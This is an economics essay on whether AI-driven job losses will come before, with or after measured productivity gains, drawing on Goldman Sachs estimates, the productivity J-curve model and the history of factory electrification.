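Both views could be right at different times, because employers keep surplus staff but not forever. Luck found that growth in hours worked slowed most from 2022 in the American industries that had held on to the most workers through 2021. Keeping surplus staff in this way could delay a productivity gain by a year or more after the first job losses.

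The likelihood of such a fall in demand depends on where the workers' lost income goes. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued in February 2026 that demand cannot collapse while measured output rises, because in the national accounts someone must buy or invest in whatever the country produces. For AI to cause a lasting contraction, he wrote, labor income would have to fall with no compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. This rules out the popular forecast of booming output that nobody can afford, but output and employment could still fall together.

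### Fewer beginners and a higher average

Average output per worker can rise simply because below-average workers leave. Suppose that 90 of the firm's 100 workers are experienced and make 1.05 units each, while ten beginners make 0.55 each, for the same total of 100. The firm stops replacing beginners who leave because it expects AI to do their work, but the AI does none of it. Once all ten are gone, output has fallen to 94.5, yet output per worker has risen by 5 percent, even though the remaining workers each make no more than before.

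Job losses and a rise in measured labor productivity appear together here, but the productivity gain is not real. Total factor productivity (TFP), which weights hours by pay, would not change if the beginners' pay matched their output. The effect on the national average depends on the beginners staying out of work. If they take other jobs in which they produce 0.4 each, national output per worker falls by 1.5 percent.

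Changes in the composition of the workforce can have large effects on productivity in unusual times. Syverson thinks that these changes, and changes in how intensively firms used their workers and equipment, explain most of the jump and later drop in American productivity during the pandemic, when layoffs fell heavily on restaurants and hotels. The effects are normally modest. In EPI's breakdown of American business cycles since 1948, changes in the quality of the workforce, mainly rising education, added at most 0.4 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. A hiring freeze could have an effect of about that size. If beginners who were half as productive as their colleagues made up 1 percent of the workforce and then disappeared from it, output per worker would rise by about half a percent.

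### Which measure the argument applies to

The argument holds for labor productivity and for displacement that leaves people unemployed. If AI does the work, domestic companies supply the AI, and the people it replaces remain unemployed, output per hour has to rise as jobs disappear. Flat labor productivity over several years would therefore be good evidence against mass unemployment in the United States caused by AI that can do people's jobs. It would be much weaker evidence against people moving into worse jobs, and weaker still in a country that imports its AI.

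So-so automation saves little money, so it adds little to TFP. But if the ten workers stay jobless, it raises output per worker by 11 percent, as much as a far cheaper service would. Much of the apparent disagreement between Acemoglu and Baker comes from their use of different measures. Acemoglu forecasts TFP, which can stay almost flat while people lose work, whereas Baker is talking about output per hour, which has to rise in the same circumstances.

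## The case that job losses will come late or stay small

A firm can use AI to produce more with the staff it already has, so output per hour can rise before anyone loses a job. Some economists think AI will eventually displace many workers but expect employers to wait until the next recession to cut jobs. Others expect job losses to stay small because AI will spread slowly and leave plenty of work for people.

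### Goldman Sachs's estimate

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has made the most detailed case that job losses will come late. In October 2026, its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent, and uses historical data to estimate how many jobs a gain of that size eliminates. Zhao (赵), in *5年消失25%岗位*, a Chinese account of the research, gives the ratios. In the past, each 1 percent rise in labor productivity that came from new technology added 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points to the rate of job loss and took about 0.2 points off the hiring rate. Data on separate industries gave similar results. Scaling up to 15 percent gives the forecast:

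jobs lost: 15 × 0.6 = 9 percent

slower hiring: 15 × 0.2 = 3 percent

The 9 percent is not a forecast of unemployment, because many people who lose a job soon find another and some stop looking. The same 1 percent gain therefore raised unemployment by at most 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the effect faded after about two years. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, Briggs spread the loss of about 15 million American jobs over ten years and expected unemployment to rise by less than a point in any one year. American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million. If they created 5 percent more, they would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, enough for everyone displaced.

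Briggs expects this because new technology has always led to new kinds of work, though he is less sure it will happen quickly enough. Acemoglu replied on the same podcast that no economic law makes job creation keep up with job destruction, and that since 1980 the United States has created fewer jobs than before for workers without a college degree. He expects a net loss of less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs over five years. That is less than 9 percent, but his forecast is gloomier in one respect, because Briggs expects the net loss to disappear in the long run.

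The 9 percent estimate depends on two uncertain numbers, the productivity gain from AI and the jobs lost per point of productivity. In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague put displacement at 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14, using the same 15 percent productivity gain, so the increase must come from a higher estimate of jobs lost per point. If AI raised productivity by only 5 percent, the same method would put displacement at 3 percent. The method also assumes that a large gain eliminates jobs in the same proportion as smaller gains did in the past.

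### Why employers might wait for a recession

Briggs found that automation displaces few workers when the economy is healthy and more when it slows. In his industry data, a 1 percent productivity gain raised unemployment by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points if unemployment was already rising. He also studied 25 occupations that earlier technology had hit especially hard, including photo processors, typists and bank tellers. Employment in these occupations fell by about 25 percent on average over five years, and by about 4 percent more for every additional point of national unemployment. Routine jobs in general have disappeared mostly during recessions.

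A one-point rise in unemployment ordinarily means that about 1 percent fewer people are in work, so a 4 percent fall is much larger than the average occupation experiences in a recession. However, some of these occupations may be sensitive to recessions for reasons unrelated to technology. A company with fewer orders, for example, needs fewer order clerks. The industry result also only partly supports the idea that layoffs are delayed until a recession. Adding 0.1 to 0.2 points to 0.3 to 0.4 makes the effect perhaps 50 percent larger, so a good deal of displacement happened in good times too.

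Severance pay is one reason for a firm to delay replacing workers with AI. In the earlier example, a firm has 100 workers, each paid 1 a year, and an AI service can do the work of ten of them for 9.5 a year. If dismissing the ten costs half a year's pay each, the firm would spend 5 to save 0.5 a year and need ten years to recover the money, so the service isn't worth adopting. If a recession then cuts the firm's sales from 100 units to 90, ten workers have nothing to do, and the firm pays the severance anyway. When sales recover, hiring ten people would cost 10 a year and the service 9.5, so the firm buys the service and the ten jobs are permanently lost.

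If the service costs only 2, the firm recovers the severance in less than eight months, so any delay must have other causes. Layoffs in a profitable year damage morale, and the best of the remaining staff may leave for competitors that are hiring. Managers also have personal reasons to keep people. The political writer Richard Hanania listed eight, including having people to boss around and not wanting to feel like "a bad guy" (described in Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Hanania offered them as reasons some jobs may survive AI indefinitely. But a recession weakens several of them, because a manager can blame the economy and competitors are cutting staff as well. Briggs's colleagues David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei cite research suggesting that companies use recessions to lay off workers in their less productive areas (quoted in Lichtenberg 2025, *Goldman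 economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*).

In its outlook for 2027, published in November 2026, Goldman expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect on jobs. It forecasts GDP growth of 2.4 percent in 2027 and no recession. The theory ties job losses to a recession, and Goldman has not said when one will come, so another year of few layoffs would be consistent with the theory. A recession in which occupations exposed to AI fared no worse than others would be strong evidence against it.

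### Why the gains would come first

If employers adopt AI in good times but keep their staff, measured productivity rises before the layoffs. Suppose a firm's sales grow from 100 units to 110 over a few years. It uses an AI service to fill the extra orders and keeps all 100 workers, so output per worker rises by 10 percent. Then a recession cuts sales back to 100 units. The firm can make these with 90 workers and the service, so it dismisses ten people, years after the productivity gain first appeared in the statistics.

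Goldman Sachs predicted in earlier research that AI would begin to have a measurable effect on American GDP in 2027, and its latest outlook puts the larger job losses after that year. This order is the reverse of the fear that workers will lose out before there is any extra income to compensate them. If it is right, several years of rising productivity and low unemployment would not show that workers had escaped job losses.

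The order depends on sales growing. If the firm kept everyone and still sold 100 units, the productivity gain would appear only when it cut staff. Many firms seem to be aiming for growth. In 2025, Goldman asked 100 of its investment bankers how their clients used AI. Their answers indicated that 47 percent of the companies were using it to raise revenue and productivity and 11 percent to reduce headcount, according to Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025).

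If a firm adopts AI only after a recession has eliminated the jobs, the order reverses again, and job losses come before the productivity gain by perhaps a year or two. With 90 workers making 90 units, output per worker is no higher than before the slump, and it rises only when sales recover. Briggs himself says companies tend to automate as the economy starts to slow, so both sequences could occur in the same recession.

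### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change work over decades. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from the development and adoption of products. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the economy changes only as people and companies use the products, so workplaces can change slowly even while laboratories make rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so their use of "normal" allows for major effects.

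On the Goldman podcast, Neil Thompson of MIT gave practical reasons for slow adoption. An AI system at a doctor's office might be able to check patients in, but to give medical advice it needs their private records, and somebody has to arrange secure access. The finished system also has to be cheaper than the person, which it may not be if the work demands great accuracy. Large businesses will generally solve these problems before small ones. Thompson noted that computers could have taken over many routine tasks since the 1980s, yet firms have automated only a fraction of them.

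Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat, the core task, shrinks while the bun, checking and supervision, grows. In July 2026 he went further, saying that AI would do any task that can be specified precisely and that people would still decide what needs doing (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*).

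However, supervision work that protects jobs also holds back productivity. If all ten workers whose tasks the AI took over now check its output, the firm still needs 100 people to make 100 units, so output per worker has not risen. Measured productivity rises only if checking takes less time than the original task, or if the checked work is better and statisticians record the improvement. Growth in supervision work is therefore a reason to expect both productivity gains and job losses to come slowly.

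Radiology is the usual example of a job that survived. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent each case is and sign the report. But an aging population needs more scans with or without AI, so the shortage does not prove that automation raised demand for radiologists.

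### When cheaper output creates jobs

Whether automation reduces employment also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the quantity they buy for each 1 percent fall in price.

Suppose an AI tool that costs almost nothing lets each of the firm's 100 workers make 1.25 units instead of 1. The cost of a unit falls from 1 to 0.80, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. The number of workers it then needs is:

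workers = 100 × 1.25^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

Employment falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Output per worker is 25 percent higher in every row, so the same productivity gain can go with a loss of 11 jobs or an increase of 25.

The threshold is higher when the AI is expensive, because customers' money then pays for software as well as workers. With the service that replaces ten workers for 2, the firm would need an elasticity of about 1.3 to get back to 100 employees. With the so-so service, which costs 9.5 and barely lowers the price, it would need an elasticity of about 21, and demand for hardly any product is that responsive.

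Past automation has sometimes added jobs and sometimes cut them. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) recount that mechanization eliminated farm jobs but created factory jobs by making manufacturing workers more productive. Thompson observes that satellite navigation took over knowing the streets, the most expert part of a taxi driver's job. Wages fell, but far more people now drive for a living, partly because the work became easier to enter, which is a separate effect from cheaper rides. Spell checkers, by contrast, left fewer proofreaders, who earned more for the harder work that remained.

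Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He has since invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource once it can be used more efficiently, and suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. Customers would then have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number of people working the same hours. Demand for software might grow that much, but demand for tax returns would not, because a household needs only one a year.

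### Faster AI and fewer hires

AI has improved and spread faster than many skeptics expected. Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread more quickly than any earlier technology with comparable data, including the personal computer and the internet. This is a serious problem for forecasts that assume slow adoption, but using a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a department around one. According to Zhao, only 23 percent of American establishments had made AI part of even some of their routine work by October 2026.

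Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a future with AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, so better AI would not in itself refute it. It is less clear whether supervision will remain human work. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not manage other AIs, since developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job and train models on the recordings. Narayanan answers that people will be unwilling to hand over open-ended work because of dangers nobody can foresee. His answer depends on what employers choose, and those who accept the risk could undercut cautious competitors. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan allows that his framework might fail after a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly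 put everyone out of work.

A different reply is that the losses have already begun, through hiring. The reasons for delaying dismissals until a recession don't apply here, because an employer who never hires someone pays no severance, upsets no colleagues and needs no excuse. When the firm's sales grew to 110 units and it bought the service instead of recruiting, ten people missed out on jobs just as output per worker rose. Layoffs would still come later than the productivity gain, but displacement would arrive with the gain if it includes people who were never hired.

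In late 2026, American employers were reporting roughly that pattern of low hiring and few layoffs. With earlier technologies, Briggs found that the share of workers leaving or losing their jobs each year rose in 19 of his 25 occupations, by 3.8 percentage points on average, whereas hiring rates fell in only 13, by 0.7 points. Either AI is working differently from them, or something else is holding back hiring. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Briggs attributed the slowdown in job growth that began in the second half of 2025 to uncertainty over tariffs and lower immigration. By June he estimated that AI was reducing job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month. At that rate, it would take more than 25 years to reach the 3 percent reduction in employment that he expects AI to cause through slower hiring alone.

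## The productivity J-curve: how investment can hide output

When a company reorganizes around a new technology, its employees redesign procedures, tidy up records and train one another. This work creates valuable methods that the company can use for years, but it comes before any improvement in sales. Economists call spending of this kind intangible investment because it creates an asset with no physical form. The American national accounts count some of it, notably software and research and development (R&D), as investment and so include it in GDP. They treat most training and reorganization as a running cost, like heating, so the resulting asset never appears as output.

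Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission makes official statistics understate the productivity gains from a new general purpose technology at first and overstate them later. If they are right, and the omission is large, flat official productivity is weaker evidence against job losses than Baker and Oxford Economics suppose. But the model does not itself predict job losses.

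### How a hidden asset distorts the figures

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and for one year it assigns five of them to redesign how it takes orders and teach customers to buy online. Recorded output falls to 95 units while the firm still employs 100 people, so recorded output per worker drops by 5 percent. If the new process is worth as much as the 5 units the firm gave up, true output is still 100, because the firm has produced 95 units of product and an asset worth 5.

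The next year the five return to their old work, and the new process adds 1 unit to the firm's output. Recorded output rises to 101, 6.3 percent more than the year before, with the same staff and no new equipment on the books. Standard growth accounting attributes the whole rise to TFP because it doesn't count the process as an asset, though the firm built it earlier by giving up sales. If the process adds 1 unit in each of eight years, the firm earns a return of about 12 percent a year on the 5 units it gave up.

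Measured productivity growth was too low in the first year and too high in the second. When a whole economy adopts a technology, the same thing happens over a much longer period. Early on, companies put a lot of work into hidden assets but have few in use, so official figures understate growth. Later they have many in use and add to them more slowly, so official figures overstate growth. A graph of the error dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Lawrence Summers pointed out the resemblance to an older J-curve, in which a country's trade balance first worsens after a devaluation and then improves.

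Companies can also use hidden assets to build more hidden assets. A company whose staff have just learned to run one AI system may use that experience to install the next one instead of making more of its product. The uncounted output and uncounted input then partly offset each other in the accounts, but the recorded gain is delayed. Because AI keeps improving, firms may reorganize several times before their operations stabilize, which could make the delay longer than for a technology that arrives more or less finished.

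### The formula

In the 2018 draft of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expressed the error in one line:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (gI − gK)

- z is the market price of one unit of the recorded investment, such as a computer.
- λ is the value of that unit once it is installed, including the hidden assets that come with it.
- λ/z is therefore the multiplier, the total value per dollar of recorded investment. Subtracting 1 leaves the hidden part.
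- I is the quantity of recorded investment and Y is recorded output, so zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output.
- gI is the growth rate of that investment, and gK is the growth rate of the economy's capital as a whole.

Suppose each dollar spent on computers comes with two dollars of training and reorganization, so the multiplier is 3, and that recorded investment is 2 percent of output and grows 30 percentage points a year faster than capital. The error is (3 − 1) × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.012, so official figures understate TFP growth by 1.2 percentage points a year. In a January 2020 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hidden investment against true output instead of recorded output, which lowers the error in this example to about 1.1 points.

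The last term is there because statisticians miss hidden assets both as output, when firms build them, and as an input, when firms use them. If investment grows no faster than capital, the two omissions cancel, and measured growth is about right however large the hidden assets are. The table shows a hypothetical technology with a multiplier of 3.

| Stage | Recorded investment, share of output | Investment growth minus capital growth | True minus measured TFP growth |
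|---|---|---|---|
| First trials | 0.1% | 50 points | 0.1 points |
| Rapid build-up | 2% | 30 points | 1.2 points |
| Leveling off | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Slowdown | 4% | −5 points | −0.4 points |

When companies are first trying out a technology, spending on it is too small a share of the economy to hide much growth, even if that spending is rising fast. The J-curve is therefore a poor explanation for weak productivity in the years when hardly any companies used AI.

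### Estimating hidden assets from share prices

The multiplier covers assets that are by definition missing from companies' books, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from stock market values. If a company has $10 million of recorded assets and investors value it at $30 million, they would count the other $20 million as hidden assets, which gives a multiplier of 3.

The R&D estimates come from comparing listed American firms with one another, using more than 265,000 yearly observations from 1962 to 2017. An extra dollar of total recorded assets went with about one extra dollar of market value, as expected. An extra dollar of accumulated R&D went with between $1.51 and $2.84, depending on which other differences between companies the analysis allowed for. Investors were apparently paying for something beyond the research budget, such as the skills and organization a company needs to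 turn research into products.

They had no comparable company data on computers, so they assumed a multiplier of 10 for hardware and software. They based this on a 2002 study that estimated the market value of a dollar of computer capital at about $12, with a standard error of $4. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about $4 to $20.

| Recorded investment | Multiplier | Adjusted TFP level compared with official level |
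|---|---|---|
| R&D | Estimated year by year | 1.6% lower (end of 2017) |
| Computer hardware | Assumed to be 10 | 3.2% higher (end of 2016) |
| Software | Assumed to be 10 | 12.4% higher (start of 2017) |

R&D comes with many hidden assets, but correcting for them changes productivity growth only slightly. Companies have spent steadily on research for decades, so investment and capital have grown at similar rates. Hardware had reached the later part of the curve, where investment had slowed, and by the end of the period official figures overstated annual productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Software investment was still growing quickly. Because of software-related assets, official figures understated annual growth by as much as 1.25 points at the end of the 1990s, almost nothing around 2010, and 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

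The published paper puts the combined effect of hardware and software at 15.9 percent of the TFP level by the end of 2017. The missing output is worth trillions of dollars over the decades, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed multiplier. If the multiplier were 4 instead of 10, each dollar of recorded investment would bring three dollars of hidden assets instead of nine, and the correction would shrink to roughly a third of its size.

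### Objections to the estimates

Adjusting for hidden assets does not explain the productivity slowdown that made the J-curve idea popular. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 percentage points. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the hidden assets, growth fell from 2.20 percent to 0.71 percent, a drop of 1.49 points. The adjusted slowdown is larger because companies had been building hidden assets even faster during the 1990s. By the end of 2004, the adjusted TFP level was already 11.3 percent above the official one. The 2018 draft reached the same conclusion, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues have never offered the J-curve as a full explanation of the slowdown.

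They noted that the result depends on holding the multiplier for hardware and software constant. If each dollar of software required more reorganization after 2004 than before, the official figures would have missed more growth in the later period, and the slowdown would look milder. But each dollar could just as well have required less reorganization, once companies had learned how to install such systems and could buy them ready-made.

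Share prices are also an unreliable guide to what a company owns. Suppose investors value a company with $100 million of recorded assets at $300 million, and its shares then fall until it is worth $225 million. The estimate of its hidden assets drops from $200 million to $125 million, even though its staff know as much as before. A high share price may also reflect expected monopoly profits, which the model excludes by assuming perfect competition. Estimates based on share prices will therefore show large hidden assets whenever investors are enthusiastic about AI, whether or not they turn out to be right.

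The method finds only hidden assets that accompany recorded spending by listed companies. It would miss a government-run training program, or know-how that a company builds without buying anything that counts as investment.

Two newer studies deal with some of these problems. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure spending on software, research, design, training and organization directly. They found a J-curve within individual firms. Companies often book such spending as a cost of that year's output. So when a firm pays consultants to redesign its processes, their hours count in the national total of hours worked, but their work adds nothing to GDP.

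*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) estimated the software multiplier instead of assuming it, using data on listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that hidden assets linked to software lowered measured American TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year, about twice the peak it reports from the original study for the same period. Adding R&D and organizational capital, the value of a company's management systems and working methods, raised the figure to 1.6 points in 2019. The effects in France, Germany and Japan were much smaller. In Britain, organizational capital lowered measured growth by up to 0.8 points, but after 2018 it caused growth to be overstated, as the model predicts.

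These results support the idea that the United States had an unusually deep J-curve, but the data behind them are rough. Bounfour and colleagues estimated how much software each company owned by applying the average share of software in its industry's assets to the company's total, then adding an allowance for subscriptions based on a Japanese survey. Some national multipliers came out below 1, which would mean that investors valued an asset at less than it cost. Bounfour and colleagues considered these anomalies and replaced them with the estimate for all five countries together. They report that setting these multipliers to 1 instead, which assumes no hidden investment, would not have changed their conclusions.

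The American curve had not turned upward by 2019. Bounfour and colleagues think that earlier investments were paying off by then, but that companies were building new hidden assets even faster. If they are right, the cost of investing in a new wave of technology can hide the gains from the previous one in productivity statistics.

### Applying the model to AI spending

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough early calculation of how much hidden investment in AI it would take to explain the slowdown in American growth. GDP grew by 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17 percent from 2010 to 2017. To explain the whole slowdown in 2017, companies would have needed to create $107 billion of hidden assets that year. Recorded corporate investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so each recorded dollar would have had to be accompanied by $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden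 assets. The calculation did not measure the actual ratio. The researchers considered the required ratio plausible for 2017, given the much higher ratio for computers, but not for earlier years, when spending on AI was far lower.

No one seems to have published an estimate that applies the formula to the AI spending of 2025 and 2026. Bounfour and colleagues, whose data end before the boom in generative AI, expect AI to produce a stronger J-curve in the United States than elsewhere because American companies invest more in it. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) described heavy investment ahead of measurable gains as characteristic of general purpose technologies. It also said AI spending is hard to measure because economists have to infer it from several sources, such as the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, and what counts as AI is open to question in each one.

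Even good spending data might not be enough, because the companies that build AI data centers are mostly not the ones that have to reorganize. In the 1990s an insurer would buy computers, which the accounts recorded as investment, and retrain its staff to use them. The formula could estimate the retraining from the purchase. An insurer that adopts AI today may simply pay for a subscription, which counts as a running cost, and can spend a year rebuilding its claims department without recording any investment. Applying the old multiplier of 10 to spending on data centers could therefore badly overstate or understate hidden assets, because it might credit cloud companies with assets they don't have and miss those that their customers are building.

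*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates total US AI production, including the research and training of models, and adjusts it for quality using the prices developers charge for access to their models. This could reveal output at AI companies that official statistics miss, but it does not measure how their customers are reorganizing.

The think tank Brookings points to free AI services and to AI features that software companies add to existing products without raising the price. People who use them save time, but GDP does not rise to match. Unlike the output hidden in a J-curve, this benefit may never show up in the statistics. It also cannot provide tax revenue or wages for people who lose their jobs, since nobody pays for it. Brookings notes that AI also has unmeasured costs.

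Recent American figures only partly fit the J-curve. Philip Luck of CSIS calculated that capital grew more slowly through 2025 than it had from 2013 to 2019, which he finds hard to reconcile with a technology boom unless official statistics badly mismeasure intangible assets. The J-curve proposes exactly this kind of mismeasurement. Its formula compares investment in the new technology with capital as a whole, so slow growth in other kinds of capital would widen the gap between them. The near-zero growth in adjusted TFP that Luck reported is also consistent with the J-curve's investment phase, but it is equally consistent with AI having had no effect.

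Labor productivity has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, compared with 1.3 percent from 2013 to 2019. The investment phase should lower measured growth. Something else may be raising it by more, as Luck believes, or the investment phase may already be ending, as Brynjolfsson argued in Fortune in February 2026.

### What the model implies about jobs

The pure model predicts low measured productivity without job losses. The five workers who redesign the ordering process are still on the payroll, but they make nothing that statisticians count, so measured productivity looks weak. Employment could even rise for a time, as Summers expected.

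Job losses and weak measured productivity can occur together only if something else happens at the same time. The next table compares four versions of the firm. It assumes that the AI supplier is domestic and employs nobody, and that workers who leave do not find other jobs.

| | People working | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker | Hidden output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
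| Ten workers build hidden assets | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 10 |
| AI replaces ten workers | 90 | 100 | 1.11 | 0 |
| AI replaces ten, and ten others build hidden assets | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 10 |

In the last row, a tenth of the workers have lost their jobs and recorded output per worker has not changed. Baker's arithmetic still holds for true output, which is 100 with only 90 people working. The improvement doesn't appear in official statistics because the firm has put all of it into assets that aren't counted there.

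But the gain disappears completely only if new hidden investment is as large a share of output as the lost jobs are of employment. If AI eliminated 1 percent of American jobs, or about 1.6 million, companies would have to increase hidden investment by about 1 percent of GDP, roughly $300 billion a year. With a multiplier of 3, they could do that by raising recorded investment by $150 billion, which is quite possible during an investment boom. Concealing the loss of 10 percent of jobs would take about $3 trillion of additional hidden investment a year. The largest estimate from Bounfour and colleagues, 1.6 points of missing growth in a single year, suggests that hidden investment might mask the loss of 1 or 2 percent of jobs in a year. It could mask further losses only if it kept rising as a share of output. The J-curve could therefore hide moderate displacement from official statistics, but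 probably not mass unemployment.

In the last row of the table, the firm dismisses ten people while it needs ten others to build something, plausibly because the two groups have different skills. A claims clerk whose work the software has taken over may not know how to redesign a claims department. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which a new technology slows productivity because highly skilled workers turn from production to developing knowledge. Demand would then rise for some workers while others lost their jobs. Anticipatory cuts could also cause job losses during the investment phase, but without any hidden assets.

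Job losses could also come at the end of the investment phase. Suppose ten workers spend a year building a new process, and the firm dismisses them once it works. If the process adds 2 units, the remaining 90 people make 92 units, and recorded output per worker rises from 0.90 to 1.02. The layoffs and the gain arrive together, as they did at the cautious firm that kept its staff until the new process worked. But the official figures overstate the gain because they don't count the work of building the process as output.

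Workers can fall behind financially during the investment phase even if they keep their jobs. In the model, a share of income shifts from labor to the owners of capital as intangible assets become more important. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention "Engels' pause", a period of about half a century during the British industrial revolution when industry advanced but wages stagnated.

Hours worked offer a rough way to tell a pure J-curve from one with job losses. Luck notes that American hours were still rising between 1987 and 1995, when personal computers were already common in offices but productivity growth was modest, as one would expect if companies were keeping people busy learning to use a new technology. In July 2026 he found that hours were falling. Hidden investment alone would not cause that, so even if AI is producing a J-curve, something else must be reducing work, whether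 AI replacing people, lower immigration or employers shedding staff they had kept since the pandemic.

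## Electrified factories, 1890–1930: output, productivity and jobs

Electricity is the usual example of a technology whose productivity gains came late. The economic historian Paul David compared it with computers in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, which retells his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. The large gain in American factories came in the 1920s. Total hours worked in factories grew for most of the period before then, so electrification is not a clear precedent for workers being displaced before productivity gains are measured.

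### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts running the length of each ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts even if a different layout would have suited the work better. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

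*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors replaced this system in three stages. At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which was called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. In the last stage, unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

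Group drive cut production costs by less than 1 percent through fuel savings. It typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal than a steam engine with shafts, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Manufacturers gained far more from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, they could place machines in the order of the work, so that people spent less time carrying materials, and run cranes where the belts had hung. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts and could have skylights. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarizing manufacturers' own reports, so successful conversions were probably overrepresented.

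Unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War, and one shoe factory in Maine still turned its line shafts with electric motors in 1962. Few owners would scrap a working power system, and designing a new plant around motors was easier than converting an old one. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. Much of this was the sort of reorganization that counts as hidden investment in the J-curve model.

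### Hours worked and output per hour

Devine reproduces the economist John Kendrick's estimates for American manufacturing. The table sets the 1899 figures to 100 and adds Devine's figures for electric motors.

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Hours worked | Output | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
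| 1909 | 25% | 139 | 158 | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 174 | 222 | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 165 | 364 | 220 | 107 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors grew to supply more than half the power for factory machinery. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent a year, and hours worked grew by 74 percent over the two decades. In the 1920s, output per hour rose by 5.6 percent a year, and hours worked fell by 5 percent over the decade. The first net loss of factory work therefore came in the same decade as the faster productivity growth. Figures ten years apart cannot show which came first, and the severe recession of 1920–21 could have cut hours before factories reorganized.

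The loss was small because factory output grew 64 percent between 1919 and 1929. If output had not grown, factories would have needed 42 percent fewer hours of labor.

Electricity was only one cause of these changes. Damron (2025) reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that David and a later group of researchers credited it with a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929. The fall in hours must also have had other causes.

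### Places that electrified early

National averages combine factories that had cheap electricity with others that could not get it. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) separated the two using census figures for industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants had an advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. The researchers compared the gap between these industries and others in counties near such plants with the same gap elsewhere.

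Fiszbein and colleagues found faster productivity growth near power plants as early as 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometers of a plant had raised output per worker about 10 percent more in an industry that needed a lot of power than in one that needed little. When they compared industries without using location, they found the familiar long delay in productivity gains. The early gains near plants seriously challenge David's account, in which factories took decades to learn how to use electricity. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, many factories benefited late because they lacked cheap power, and those that had it benefited quickly.

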